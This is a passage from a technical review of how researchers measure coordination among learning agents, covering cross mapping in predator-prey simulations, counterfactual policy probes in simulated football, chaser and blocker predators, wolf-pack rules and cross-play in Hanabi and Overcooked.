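2. Pick a time T at which to estimate X. Search the rest of the record for the moments when Y's list looked most like its list at T.
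3. Look up where X was at those moments and average the values, giving the closest matches the most weight.
4. Do this for many choices of T and calculate the correlation between the estimates and the true values of X. Yuan and Shou call this the cross map skill.
5. Repeat everything with longer stretches of the record. If X influences Y, the estimates should improve, because a longer record contains closer matches. This is the "convergent" part.

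Suppose we want to know where X was when Y moved from 4 to 6. The record contains one moment when Y moved from 4.1 to 6.1 and X was at 8.1, and another when Y moved from 3.8 to 5.9 and X was at 8.0. The two X values average 8.05, close to the true 8. With a longer record, we would find a closer match, such as a move from 4.01 to 6.01, and get a better estimate.

Step 5 distinguishes influence from correlation. If Y merely tends to be high when X is high, Y's record gives a rough estimate of X, but more data soon stops improving the estimate.

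Yuan and Shou show that the method can find influence between unrelated series, for instance when one's period is a whole multiple of the other's. If X drives Y very strongly, the two move in lockstep and the influence seems to run both ways. Noise can also hide a real link. Yuan and Shou list four checks: the skill should be positive, exceed the skill obtained from artificial series with no link, grow with more data, and be higher for the supposed cause's past than for its future. Many studies apply only some of these checks. Barton and colleagues mainly looked at whether the skill grew with more data.

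### The prey as a common cause

Sugihara and colleagues designed cross mapping partly to handle shared causes. In one of their models, two fish populations respond to the same environment but never interact. Their numbers are correlated, yet cross mapping correctly detects no influence between them. One might expect it to handle shared prey just as well.

Unlike fish, which don't change the weather, predators change what their prey does. If predator A lunges and the prey swerves, predator B will swerve after it. B's track then contains information about A's lunge, even if B has never paid attention to A. Sugihara and colleagues count this kind of indirect link as causation, so if foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass, foxes and grass are causally linked. That may be right for ecology, but by the same standard any two predators chasing the same prey would appear to be cooperating.

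The prey can link two predators in two ways. It is a common cause because both predators follow it, and it passes the effects of each predator's actions on to the other. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* presents a version of cross mapping that accounts for time lags as a way to untangle such chains, though Yuan and Shou warn that lag-based checks aren't foolproof.

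Barton and colleagues could change how one of the animals behaved, which ecologists usually can't do. In the test episodes, they replaced one predator's behavior with the irregular motion of a double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another. The modified predator no longer chased anything, so the prey could not be a common cause of its motion and that of the other two predators. If the other predators' tracks still contained traces of the pendulum's motion, the modified predator must have influenced them.

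Replacing a partner with a pendulum worked as intended for the predators that the experimenters already understood. Cross mapping found that the pendulum strongly influenced the spring predators, which could not avoid its influence, but found no effect on the chasers distinguishable from zero. The pendulum's influence on the MADDPG predators was perhaps slightly greater than on the chasers.

The pendulum removes the common cause, but it can still influence the other predators through the prey. If it swings close to the prey, the prey will dodge and the other predators will follow. The chasers serve as a control for this effect because they respond only to the prey. Their score was close to zero, so the effect seems to have been too weak to detect, at least with their prey. But the prey in the MADDPG condition had learned different evasive moves and may have reacted more to the pendulum. So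 even the slight excess for the trained predators may not come from one predator adjusting to another.

### How much the null result rules out

The paper's introduction says that the algorithm "does not exhibit coordinated behavior", but its discussion says only that the researchers did not find strong evidence of coordination. The wording in the discussion is closer to what they measured.

With only ten episodes on each side, a difference must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for a standard comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate influence. The ten episodes varied the starting positions but not the training, and a second training run with the same settings might have produced a team that behaved differently.

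The test episodes were also much longer than the training episodes, at 2,000 steps rather than 25, because cross mapping needs long records. The actors don't track time, so the length doesn't matter in itself, but the situations may differ from those in training. Every training episode started all the agents at random positions and velocities. If the predators had learned to coordinate their approach from scattered positions, they would do so at the start of a test and might then spend nearly 2,000 steps scrambling around the prey, which training had hardly covered, so the measurement would mostly reflect the scrambling rather than the coordinated approach.

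The pendulum raises a more basic problem, because a good teammate may be right to ignore it. Suppose a predator has learned to block the side of the arena that its partner is driving the prey towards. If the partner just swings about in a corner, the predator should chase the prey as if it were alone. Cross mapping would then find little influence, even though the predator would have responded to a partner that was hunting.

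The spring predators don't help with this, because springs pull regardless of what the partner is doing. They show that the method can detect a strong, unconditional link, but not that it can detect a predator that adjusts to its partner only when this is useful. A better positive control would be a hand-written team in which one predator blocks only when another is driving the prey. If cross mapping also failed to detect that coordination, we could conclude little from the result for the trained predators.

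A more suitable replacement would keep hunting. It could follow a real predator's path except for one detour, with the prey scripted to move the same way in runs with and without the detour. Any difference in the other predators' behavior would then come from the detour. Since the two runs could be compared directly, there would also be little need for cross mapping.

Despite these problems, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a team's score can't be used as a measure of its coordination. The spring predators had by far the strongest measured influence but earned less than a third as much as the highest-scoring team. The experiment does not show that trained predators in general fail to coordinate. Tsutsui and colleagues' predators, for example, divided into chasers and blockers, and in 2019 the Army group itself examined more dimensions of behavior in the pursuit game and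 reported evidence of coordination by learning agents.

### Larger teams and rewards for coordination

The same laboratory then varied the number of predators chasing one prey. The researchers expected the average influence between pairs to fall as the team grew, because each predator would spread its coordination over more partners. Such a fall would be hard to interpret. Counting each direction of influence separately, three predators form six pairs and six predators form 30, so if the average influence dropped from 0.3 to 0.1, the crude total would still rise from 1.8 to 3. A predator in a larger team might also attend closely to one neighbor and ignore the rest, which would look like weak coordination when averaged over all pairs.

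Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018), in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, proposed training agents directly for coordination rather than waiting for it to emerge. They would add the cross-mapping score as a second reward or as a term in the training objective, and set a threshold for how much influence the agents should have on each other. They reported no experiment, but they expected that agents would pursue the task at a partner's expense if the threshold were at its minimum, and would probably fall into complicated oscillations if it were at its maximum, tracking each other perfectly and ignoring the prey.

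The second prediction points to a weakness in the measure as well as in the training method. Two predators circling each other in a corner would influence each other strongly but catch nothing. Whatever the threshold, training would favor the easiest way to reach it, which is unlikely to be useful teamwork. The measure would also be hard to use in practice because cross mapping needs records far longer than a 25-step training episode.

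Asher and colleagues still think coordination is worth pursuing. They argue that a team that has only found the best actions for its training task may fail badly when the mission changes, whereas agents that can work with their partners might adapt. They assume this benefit rather than show it, and they note that most simulations keep the team fixed, so the agents get no practice adapting to new partners.

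### Changing only the teammate

We can test a learned agent's policy directly. We take a moment from a game, change only the teammate in the agent's observation, and see how the agent's action probabilities change.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, did this with simulated football players and called the result counterfactual policy divergence. At each step of a match, they replaced one part of the observation, such as the teammate's position, with ten valid alternatives drawn from a fixed distribution. They then measured how far each replacement moved the agent's policy. For one observation o and its ten altered versions o⁽¹⁾ to o⁽¹⁰⁾, we can write the average as

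D(o) = (1/10) Σₖ KL( π(·|o) ‖ π(·|o⁽ᵏ⁾) ),

and then average D(o) over the steps of the match. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, an integral replaces the sum.

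Suppose a player with the ball can only pass or dribble. With the teammate free on the left, it passes with probability 0.8 and dribbles with probability 0.2. We move the teammate behind a defender and leave the rest alone, and the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33.

If we move the teammate only slightly and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.03. If a third position doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero. The average over the three positions is 0.12. A player that always dribbles, wherever its teammate is, would get zero for all three.

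The substitution is straightforward only for a policy without memory. An agent with memory would retain information about its teammate's real past positions, which would conflict with the altered position. Liu and colleagues therefore analyzed a version of their agents that chose each action from the current observation alone.

### Football players that began to notice each other

The players were simple bodies with two arms, in teams of two. Liu and colleagues trained 32 of them together and drew four at random for each match, so every player had to play with different teammates. Besides goals, players were rewarded for moving towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal, but not directly for passing.

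At first the players learned to run at the ball. During this phase, the ball's position had a large effect on their policies. The divergence in their policies from changing the other players' positions stayed flat until about 5 billion training steps, then began to rise as teammates spread out and ran less directly at the ball. Changing the teammate's position had a larger effect than changing either opponent's.

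Some of a rise like this could come from the measure itself. Suppose an agent's steering follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and moving the teammate shifts the center of the curve by d. The divergence is then d²/(2σ²). With d = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, it is 0.125. If σ falls to 0.1, it rises to 0.5, although the teammate shifts the steering by the same amount. Agents usually act less randomly as training goes on, so the divergence can rise even if they don't respond more to their teammates. But less randomness would also raise the divergence for the ball, which peaked early, so the growing effect of teammates relative to the ball seems to be real.

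Liu and colleagues also set up a staged test. A player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and its teammate was on either the left or the right. They counted passes and interceptions over 100 short episodes for each position:

| Stage of training | Teammate | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion steps | right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion steps | left | 76 | 24 |
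| 80 billion steps | right | 56 | 27 |

The early player tried to dribble wherever its teammate was, and the 31 passes could have come from the ball sometimes running loose to the right. The later player passed to its teammate on both sides, so it probably didn't just have a fixed habit of kicking one way, although a teammate that was good at chasing loose balls would account for some of the passes. Together with the divergence, this is decent evidence that the player was responding to its teammate, and much better evidence than the match statistics alone. Over whole matches, passes were no more common late in training than early on, though passes of more than ten meters increased sharply.

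*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) applied the measure to players with humanlike bodies, which first had to learn to run and kick. After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed their policies 40 times as much as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. The other players' influence grew with further training.

A divergence above zero shows that an agent uses its teammate's position, but not that it uses it well. Liu and colleagues had switched off contact between players, so their agents were not just avoiding collisions, but a player could still produce a high divergence by shadowing its teammate for no good reason. The substituted positions can also create situations that never occur in a match. For example, a player who has just kicked the ball is always right behind it. If we move that player to the other end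 of the pitch, the policy may react strongly only because the situation is unfamiliar.

### Shifting a predator's view of its partner

The Army researchers later used a similar probe on predators trained with MADDPG in the pursuit game. *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes how to make a predator "hallucinate" its teammate in a different place. The researchers record ordinary episodes, go back to each time step, and shift the teammate's apparent position by one of five amounts, horizontally, vertically or both. They drop cases that would put the teammate outside the arena. They then calculate the predator's new acceleration and velocity and compare the velocity with the original.

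This probe avoids two of the problems with the pendulum. The partner is still hunting when the probe begins, and the prey stays where it was, so a change in the predator's action can't have come through the prey. The probe also doesn't need a long record. Each time step is a separate small experiment, and one could run it within ordinary 25-step episodes.

The way they score the change is less convincing. They express it as a percentage of the original velocity, separately for the horizontal and vertical parts:

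change = 100 × (original velocity − new velocity) / original velocity.

A velocity change from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as −200%, while an equal change from 1.00 to 1.02 counts as −2%. Zaroukian and colleagues remove outliers to deal with such extreme values, but they also average the signed horizontal and vertical changes, which can cancel out. For example, a predator whose horizontal velocity drops from 1 to 0.5 while its vertical velocity rises from 1 to 1.5 has turned by about 27 degrees. Its changes of +50% and −50% average to zero, so the measure would miss the turn. The length of the difference between the old and new velocity vectors would be a safer measure.

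They also use a ratio to compare how much each predator affects the other. The ratio shows which predator has more influence, but not whether either has much. If one predator's velocity changes by 0.2% and the other's by 0.1%, the ratio is two, just as it would be for 40% and 20%.

Zaroukian and colleagues conclude that the method can quantify coordination, but leave comparing it with other measures to future work. Running it on the predators from the 2018 experiment would be useful. If the predators changed course when a teammate appeared somewhere else, but not in response to the pendulum, the pendulum was probably the wrong kind of partner. If they responded to neither, the original conclusion would be much stronger.

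### From influence to its effect on the task

Measures of influence are less useful for showing whether the influence helps. Some reports still base claims of teamwork on the kind of behavior observed. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), a four-legged robot learned to choose between passing and running alone, depending on the defender's reactions and the ball's position. This behavior is flexible, but the robot may be responding only to the defender and the ball, without considering where its teammate is. Changing only the teammate's position would show whether the robot takes it into account.

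Teams can also coordinate without scoring any better, the reverse of the pursuit game, where the predators scored well with little sign of coordination. According to InfoQ's *Google Explores Scaling Principles for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), Google Research evaluated 180 configurations of AI agents and found that coordination between them does not reliably improve results and can make them worse.

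Jha and colleagues stopped their language-model agents from sending messages and measured how much the team lost when its members couldn't respond to each other. Policy divergence can't show how large that loss is.

The same could be done with the predators by giving each one, for a whole hunt, its teammates' positions from another episode and the prey's position from the real one. The teammates' positions would look normal but be unrelated to where they actually were. If the predators caught just as much, they were gaining nothing from watching each other, whatever the divergence. If they caught less, the experimenter would still have to check that the mismatched positions had not just disrupted their hunting, for example by retraining a team with the teammates hidden from the start and comparing its catch.

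## Simulated predators that divided into chasers and blockers

The Army laboratory trained its predators with a critic that received every teammate's observations and actions, but found hardly any coordination. Tsutsui and colleagues' predators had less help because each learned separately, yet some of them stopped running at the prey and waited elsewhere in the arena while a partner chased it.

They learned with deep Q-networks. For each situation s and action a, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward the predator can expect if it takes that action now and the best ones afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

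r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. A predator could accelerate in any of 12 directions or do nothing, and it chose ten times a second for up to 30 seconds. Training lasted a million episodes.

### Slow predators with a shared reward

Tsutsui and colleagues varied the number of predators from one to three and set their acceleration at 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. In groups, either every predator was rewarded for a catch or only the one that made it.

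A lone predator at least as fast as the prey succeeded 99% of the time, so a partner could add little. A predator slower than the prey rarely succeeded alone, much like a lone lioness in Etosha. Groups of these slower predators did far better than the independence benchmark, except for pairs in which each predator was rewarded only for its own catches.

That exception shows that adding a second predator was not enough to beat the benchmark. In one example, both kinds of pair started from the same positions. The individually rewarded predators ran at the prey along similar routes and hadn't caught it after 30 seconds. In the pair with a shared reward, one predator took a different route, and they caught the prey in three seconds.

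The benchmark is somewhat unreliable. As in the Army experiment, the prey learned too, so lone predators and groups faced different prey. The researchers also counted a hunt as successful if the prey ran out of the arena, although the predators received no reward for this in training. Two predators might drive the prey out more often than one even if they ignored each other.

The results cover 1,000 hunts per condition, 100 for each of ten random seeds. But the seeds changed only the starting positions, and each condition seems to have had just one trained team. We therefore can't tell from the tiny error bars whether a second team, trained from scratch, would also have divided into chasers and blockers.

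### Where each predator spent its time

The main evidence for different roles comes from heat maps. Tsutsui and colleagues divided the arena into 1,600 squares and counted how often each agent was in each square over the 1,000 hunts. They then correlated each predator's map with the prey's. A predator that spent its time in the same places as the prey, in the same proportions, would have a correlation of 1.

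| Slow predators | Predator 1 | Predator 2 | Predator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | | |
| Two, individual reward | 0.83 | 0.78 | |
| Two, shared reward | 0.65 | 0.01 | |
| Three, individual reward | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Three, shared reward | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

In the pair with a shared reward, predator 1 went roughly where the prey went, while predator 2's map was nothing like the prey's and was concentrated in a few places. The researchers call the first a chaser and the second a blocker. With three predators and a shared reward, only one had a map much like the prey's.

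These maps show that the predators used different parts of the arena, but not the order in which they moved. Two agents that ran around the same ring, always on opposite sides, would have identical maps even though they never met. A correlation of 0.01 could come from a blocker that shifts with every move its partner makes, or from a predator that goes to a favorite spot and stays there.

The division into chasers and blockers could also come from a lazy agent. The pair succeeded much more often than a lone predator, so it is unlikely that either predator was useless. But a predator can be useful without responding to any other agent, like the "lazy" chasers in *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning*.

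Tsutsui and colleagues also compared each predator's actions with what the lone predator's network would have chosen in the same situation. This can show that a blocker hunts differently from a solitary predator, but so would a predator that always waited in the same place. The predators usually kept their roles but sometimes swapped them, which is better evidence against a fixed waiting place. The swaps might still have been responses to the prey's movements, as they might be among the Taï chimpanzees.

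One trivial explanation does drop out. The simulation ignored contact between predators, so they had no reason to learn to steer around each other.

### Three predators and the walls

Groups of three predators did about equally well whether or not they shared the reward. Tsutsui and colleagues suggest this was partly because space was limited. Even individually rewarded predators sometimes cut off the prey by using the edge of the arena and taking advantage of the others' chasing. The edge helped block the prey's escape because the prey lost a point for leaving the arena.

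A reviewer of the paper doubted that "cooperation" could apply without a shared reward. Tsutsui and colleagues replied that hunting without one might be a more limited form of cooperation, like that of groupers and moray eels, which hunt together but don't share their prey. The reviewer's objection concerns who benefits, but even a predator hunting only for itself has good reason to watch its partner, whose chase affects where the prey will run next.

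One way to take away the walls is to let the arena wrap around, so that an agent leaving on one side reappears on the other. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity to Coevolve Cooperative Agent Behavior* (2017) used this kind of arena to evolve teams of three simulated predators that hunted two prey. When all three predators chased, predators and prey tended to go in circles. Successful teams often included blockers, which moved little except to line up with the side-to-side movements of the more aggressive predators. That sounds more like contingent responding than anything in a heat map, but a blocker that lined up with the prey would look much the same, because prey also move from side to side when a predator is close behind.

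There is also a result that points the other way on sharing. Zhao, Tang and colleagues, in *Sharing is Not Needed*, trained predators with MADDPG, the method the Army researchers used, and varied how evenly the group split the reward for a kill. Predator i, at distance dᵢ from the kill, received a share proportional to

(dᵢ + 1 − k)⁻ˢ,

where k is the smallest possible distance between two agents and s is a "selfish index". At s = 0, everyone gets the same share. At s = 2, a predator touching the prey gets 80% and a partner one unit further away gets 20%. The most selfish groups made the most kills. When movement carried a small cost, the predators that split the reward evenly almost stopped moving.

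The researchers blame free riding, which is probably right where movement is penalized. But when they took selfish teams that already hunted well and trained them further with a shared reward, the teams made fewer kills even without a movement penalty. A predator gains nothing by standing still in that case, so the credit assignment problem may be a better explanation. Tsutsui and colleagues' predators had no movement penalty, and sharing did not reduce each one's reward, which may be why they did well with it.

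Zhao and colleagues conclude that selfish agents can coordinate, but they measured coordination by the number of kills. The selfish groups' kills rose linearly with group size, as they would if the predators ignored one another and their kills added up. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether the selfish predators adjusted to each other, though it is good evidence that sharing a reward can make a group hunt worse.

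### Prey steered by people

Tsutsui and colleagues tested whether the predators had only learned the habits of the prey they trained against. They had ten men steer the prey with a joystick, for 50 hunts in each of the five slow conditions. Groups again succeeded more often than lone predators, and trios more often than pairs, so the predators' way of hunting did not depend on the prey they had trained with. The trained prey escaped more often than the men did.

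Only the prey was new in this experiment, and each predator still hunted with its usual partner, so the results don't show whether it was responding to that partner. The benchmark is also less reliable here. The lone predator sometimes behaved oddly against human players, for instance by staying in one place, perhaps because the situations were unfamiliar. Any hunts it lost this way lowered the solitary success rate, which made the benchmark easier for groups to beat.

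### Rules written by hand

To look for clues to what the predators were responding to, Tsutsui and colleagues mapped the internal activity of the predators' networks with t-SNE, which places similar states close together on a flat map. In predators trained with a shared reward, the states separated clearly by each predator's distance from the prey. The network did not receive the partner's distance from the prey as an input, so it must have computed that distance from the positions it received. In individually rewarded predators, the separation was much less clear.

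The researchers then wrote rules based on these distances for a pair of predators. Each predator first checks which of them is nearer to the prey. Predator 2 either chases the prey or ambushes it by going to a point near the top or bottom center of the arena, whichever is in its own half, and waiting there until the situation changes. Predator 1 can chase, head straight for the prey or take a shortcut. The rule-based pair behaved similarly to the trained pair.

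If the trained blocker works like this, it responds to the chaser only coarsely. The chaser's distance from the prey affects whether the blocker waits, but where it waits depends on the blocker's own position. The blocker would not shift to cover the side the chaser had left open.

The similarity doesn't establish that the trained predators follow these rules, because different rules can produce similar behavior. One reviewer asked why a rule-based version would mean that the network had learned something like it. Tsutsui and colleagues answered that it supports their interpretation without completely proving it. Another reviewer pointed out that they had shown only a correlation between the internal distances and the predators' decisions. To show causation, they would have had to alter the distances inside the network and see whether the predator acted differently. They removed the causal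 wording instead.

### Removing or replacing the chaser

Tsutsui and colleagues report no trial in which they removed or replaced a trained predator's partner, and the reviewers didn't ask for one. Just removing the blocker and counting catches would show little about whether the predators were cooperating, since success would probably fall even if the blocker had only been standing in a useful place.

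Changing the chaser and watching what the blocker does would be more informative. This should be easy because the code and trained models are public. The predators have no memory of earlier moments, and in tests they always take the action with the highest estimated value, so they always act the same way in the same situation. An experimenter could therefore replay the prey's recorded path and change only the chaser.

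Here is what four simple policies predict for a blocker that is waiting while its partner chases:

| What the experimenter changes | Fixed waiting place | Watches only the prey | Waits while its partner is nearer the prey | Covers the side its partner leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner sits in a far corner | keeps waiting | no change | starts to chase | gives up its place |
| Partner chases from the other side, equally close | keeps waiting | no change | keeps waiting | moves to the opposite side |
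| Prey takes a new path, partner still nearer | keeps waiting | adjusts to the prey | keeps waiting | moves if the open side changes |

The first row is the closest practical equivalent to removing the partner, since the network always needs a position and velocity for it. However, a motionless partner may be so unfamiliar that the blocker acts strangely, and the experimenter might mistake this for a response to losing its teammate. The second row avoids that problem because the partner is still hunting normally. If the blocker crossed to the other side, that would be strong evidence of coordination. If it kept waiting in both rows, the claim that it was collaborating with its partner would be hard to defend.

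Another replacement would test whether the blocker's ability to respond helps the pair catch prey. The experimenter could let the prey move freely and replace the blocker with a disk that travels to the blocker's usual waiting place and stops there. If the pair caught the prey just as often, the chaser needed only an obstacle. If they caught it less often, the real blocker's movements helped, although the blocker might have been responding to the prey rather than the chaser.

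### A wolf pack with two rules

A much simpler simulation shows how much a group can do without planning. *Wolf hunting strategy follows simple rules* (PhysOrg, 2011) describes how Cristina Muro and colleagues gave five identical simulated wolves two rules. Each wolf moves towards the prey until it reaches a minimum safe distance, then moves away from the other wolves that are also close to that distance.

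These wolves tracked the prey, pursued it and surrounded it, as wild packs do. They had no leader and sent no signals. Sometimes a wolf that had backed away to keep its distance from the others happened to be in the path of the fleeing prey, so it seemed to have set an ambush.

The second rule makes the wolves spread out. With only the first rule, wolves that arrived from the same side would stay bunched there. With both rules, five wolves settle into a ring about 72 degrees apart, and if an experimenter removed one, the other four should move to about 90 degrees apart. They would therefore pass a partner-removal test based on positions.

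Escobedo, Dutykh and colleagues (2015) found in *Group Size Effect on the Success of Wolves Hunting* that identical wolves can also end up in unequal positions. Packs of up to five always form a regular ring. In larger packs, the ring breaks up if the wolves get close enough to the prey, and some then circle nearer while others stay further out. An observer might well record these as two roles, although any wolf could have ended up in either.

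Escobedo and colleagues use this to explain why hunting success in Yellowstone stops rising beyond about four wolves for elk and 11 for bison. Their model can reproduce a limit of 11, but with safe distances that they chose rather than measured in the field. They also assume that a broken ring disrupts the hunt. The field researchers proposed a different explanation for the elk hunts, that wolves in larger groups hold back to avoid injury.

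The wolf model can produce the ring, but this doesn't mean real wolves use it. PhysOrg notes that the results do not prove wolves lack foresight. Robotics researchers still cite the model, for example in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026).

### Whether simple rules can be cooperation

Some researchers would say that an agent following rules like these only appears to cooperate. A wolf can keep its distance without considering the others' perspectives, which Boesch thinks hunters in different roles must do. Zhao and colleagues think selfish agents can coordinate, but that human cooperation may require a sense of acting as a shared agent.

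Tsutsui and colleagues call the hunting collaborative but argue that it doesn't require theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know or want. The training gave the predators little reason to plan far ahead. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and ten decisions a second, a catch three seconds away counts for 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of its full value.

The narrower conclusion seems right insofar as cooperation is a matter of behavior. A rule's simplicity matters less than what it refers to. "Run at the prey" doesn't mention partners. "Move away from the nearest wolves" is just as simple, but it makes each wolf adjust its position to the others, which is enough for coordination on Boesch and Boesch's scale. The wolves still fall short of collaboration, since they all do the same thing from different directions. The hand-written chaser and ambusher come closer, because they do different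 things and their roles depend partly on which predator is nearer to the prey.

The reviewers objected that a predator may have learned an implicit model of its partner even though nobody built one in, because its estimates of future reward have to reflect what the partner usually does. Tsutsui and colleagues accepted this and limited their claim to theory of mind. One reviewer suggested a linear probe, a simple formula for reading a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe could read the partner's next move from the blocker's network, the blocker would probably have learned to predict its partner, but it wouldn't necessarily have any idea of what its partner wanted.

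## Game-playing agents paired with unfamiliar partners

Tsutsui and colleagues never gave a trained predator a new partner. Researchers who train agents for cooperative games routinely pair them with new partners, mostly because they want agents that can work with people. Scores often fall sharply when the partner changes, which shows that the old partner mattered. But they could fall because the new partner is less useful, uses different signals, or creates situations that the agent never met in training.

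### Hanabi, Overcooked and cross-play

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per color, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use up a hint to identify all of a partner's cards of one color or rank. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game. A hint conveys little by itself, so players do better when they give it extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card.

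Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the other standard test, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two chefs in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. In some kitchens the chefs easily get in each other's way, and in one neither can serve a dish alone.

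Agents usually learn these games by self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. In cross-play, researchers take two agents from separate training runs and have them play together for the first time. If J(A₁, B₂) is the average score with agent A in the first seat and B in the second, then

cross-play score = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

### Two pairs with opposite signals

A small game from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) shows how two teams that each play perfectly can fail when they swap members. In the version that Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) use in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability. She can signal "on" or "off" with no penalty, or let Bob see the pet for a 3-point penalty. Bob then guesses which pet it is, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if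 he is wrong.

Suppose one pair learns that the signal "on" means cat, and another learns that it means dog. Each pair scores 10 every time. If they swap Bobs, every guess is wrong and both new pairs score −10. If Alice instead always gave up points to reveal the pet, her pair would score only 7, but she could get that score with any Bob who says what he sees.

Bob's guess depends on Alice's signal. If we change only the signal, his guess changes, and he can't see the pet, so it can't be causing both her signal and his guess. The mixed pair's score also shows this. If Bob ignored Alice, he would be right half the time and average 0. To score −10, he has to follow her signal every time and misread it.

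If Bob could secretly see the pet, his guesses would still match Alice's signals but wouldn't depend on them, so swapping partners would do no harm. If he were flexible, the swap would hurt at first, and then he would notice his mistakes and reverse the code. If he stays at −10, he has learned to respond to signals under one arbitrary convention, which lets him coordinate with his old partner but not with a new one.

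### Early results with new partners

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained alongside a model of human play. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people. They used half to train a model that imitates people and the other half to train a second model as a test partner. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the test partner, where they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people.

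People are slower than trained agents, so some of this drop in score was inevitable. To allow for that, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test partner and used its score as a "gold standard" for what was achievable. The self-play agents scored well below that, so the partner's limited skill could not explain the whole drop.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model did better than the self-play kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually moved only clockwise or only counterclockwise, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way.

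Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to stop agents from forming such conventions. In other-play, each agent trains with a partner who sees the game's interchangeable labels, such as Hanabi's colors, shuffled. A code like "red means play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see red as green. They illustrated the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and match a stranger about one time in nine, while other-play agents all choose the tenth and so always match.

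For Hanabi, they trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score equally well in self-play, so the self-play score doesn't measure how much the agents depend on private conventions. In one clash of conventions, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

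Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Each person played with both, so differences in skill can't explain the gap. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, which suggests that an agent's score with similar agents is a poor guide to its score with people.

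### Situations the agent has never met

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their results. Human-like partners behave less predictably, so training with them might simply expose an agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, but *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that it explained a good deal.

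A variant of the cat-and-dog game illustrates the problem. Alice now has many buttons, each of which lights an odd-numbered bulb for one pet and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can work out the answer whichever button she presses. Self-play agents still failed with strangers because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used, not because their conventions were incompatible. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

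To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues let separately trained agents play together and saved every tenth game state. They then continued training each agent with copies of itself, starting from these states. This let the agents practise in the kinds of situations that arise with unfamiliar partners without ever training with one.

| Kitchen | Usual training: self-play | Usual training: cross-play | Extra situations: self-play | Extra situations: cross-play |
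|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The other two kitchens had hardly any gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap in Overcooked. This fits the result in Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8, better than the result in Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remained. Carroll and colleagues' agents stuck to one direction of travel in this ring-shaped kitchen, so some of the remaining gap may well come from conflicting conventions.

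They also built new kitchens in which only one chef can see the recipe and has to convey it to the other. Extra training in unusual situations helped little there. In one kitchen, agents with the usual training scored 145 in self-play and −81 with strangers, while agents with the extra training scored 161 and −55. Agents had learned codes in self-play, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and practice in unusual situations doesn't teach them the codes that strangers use.

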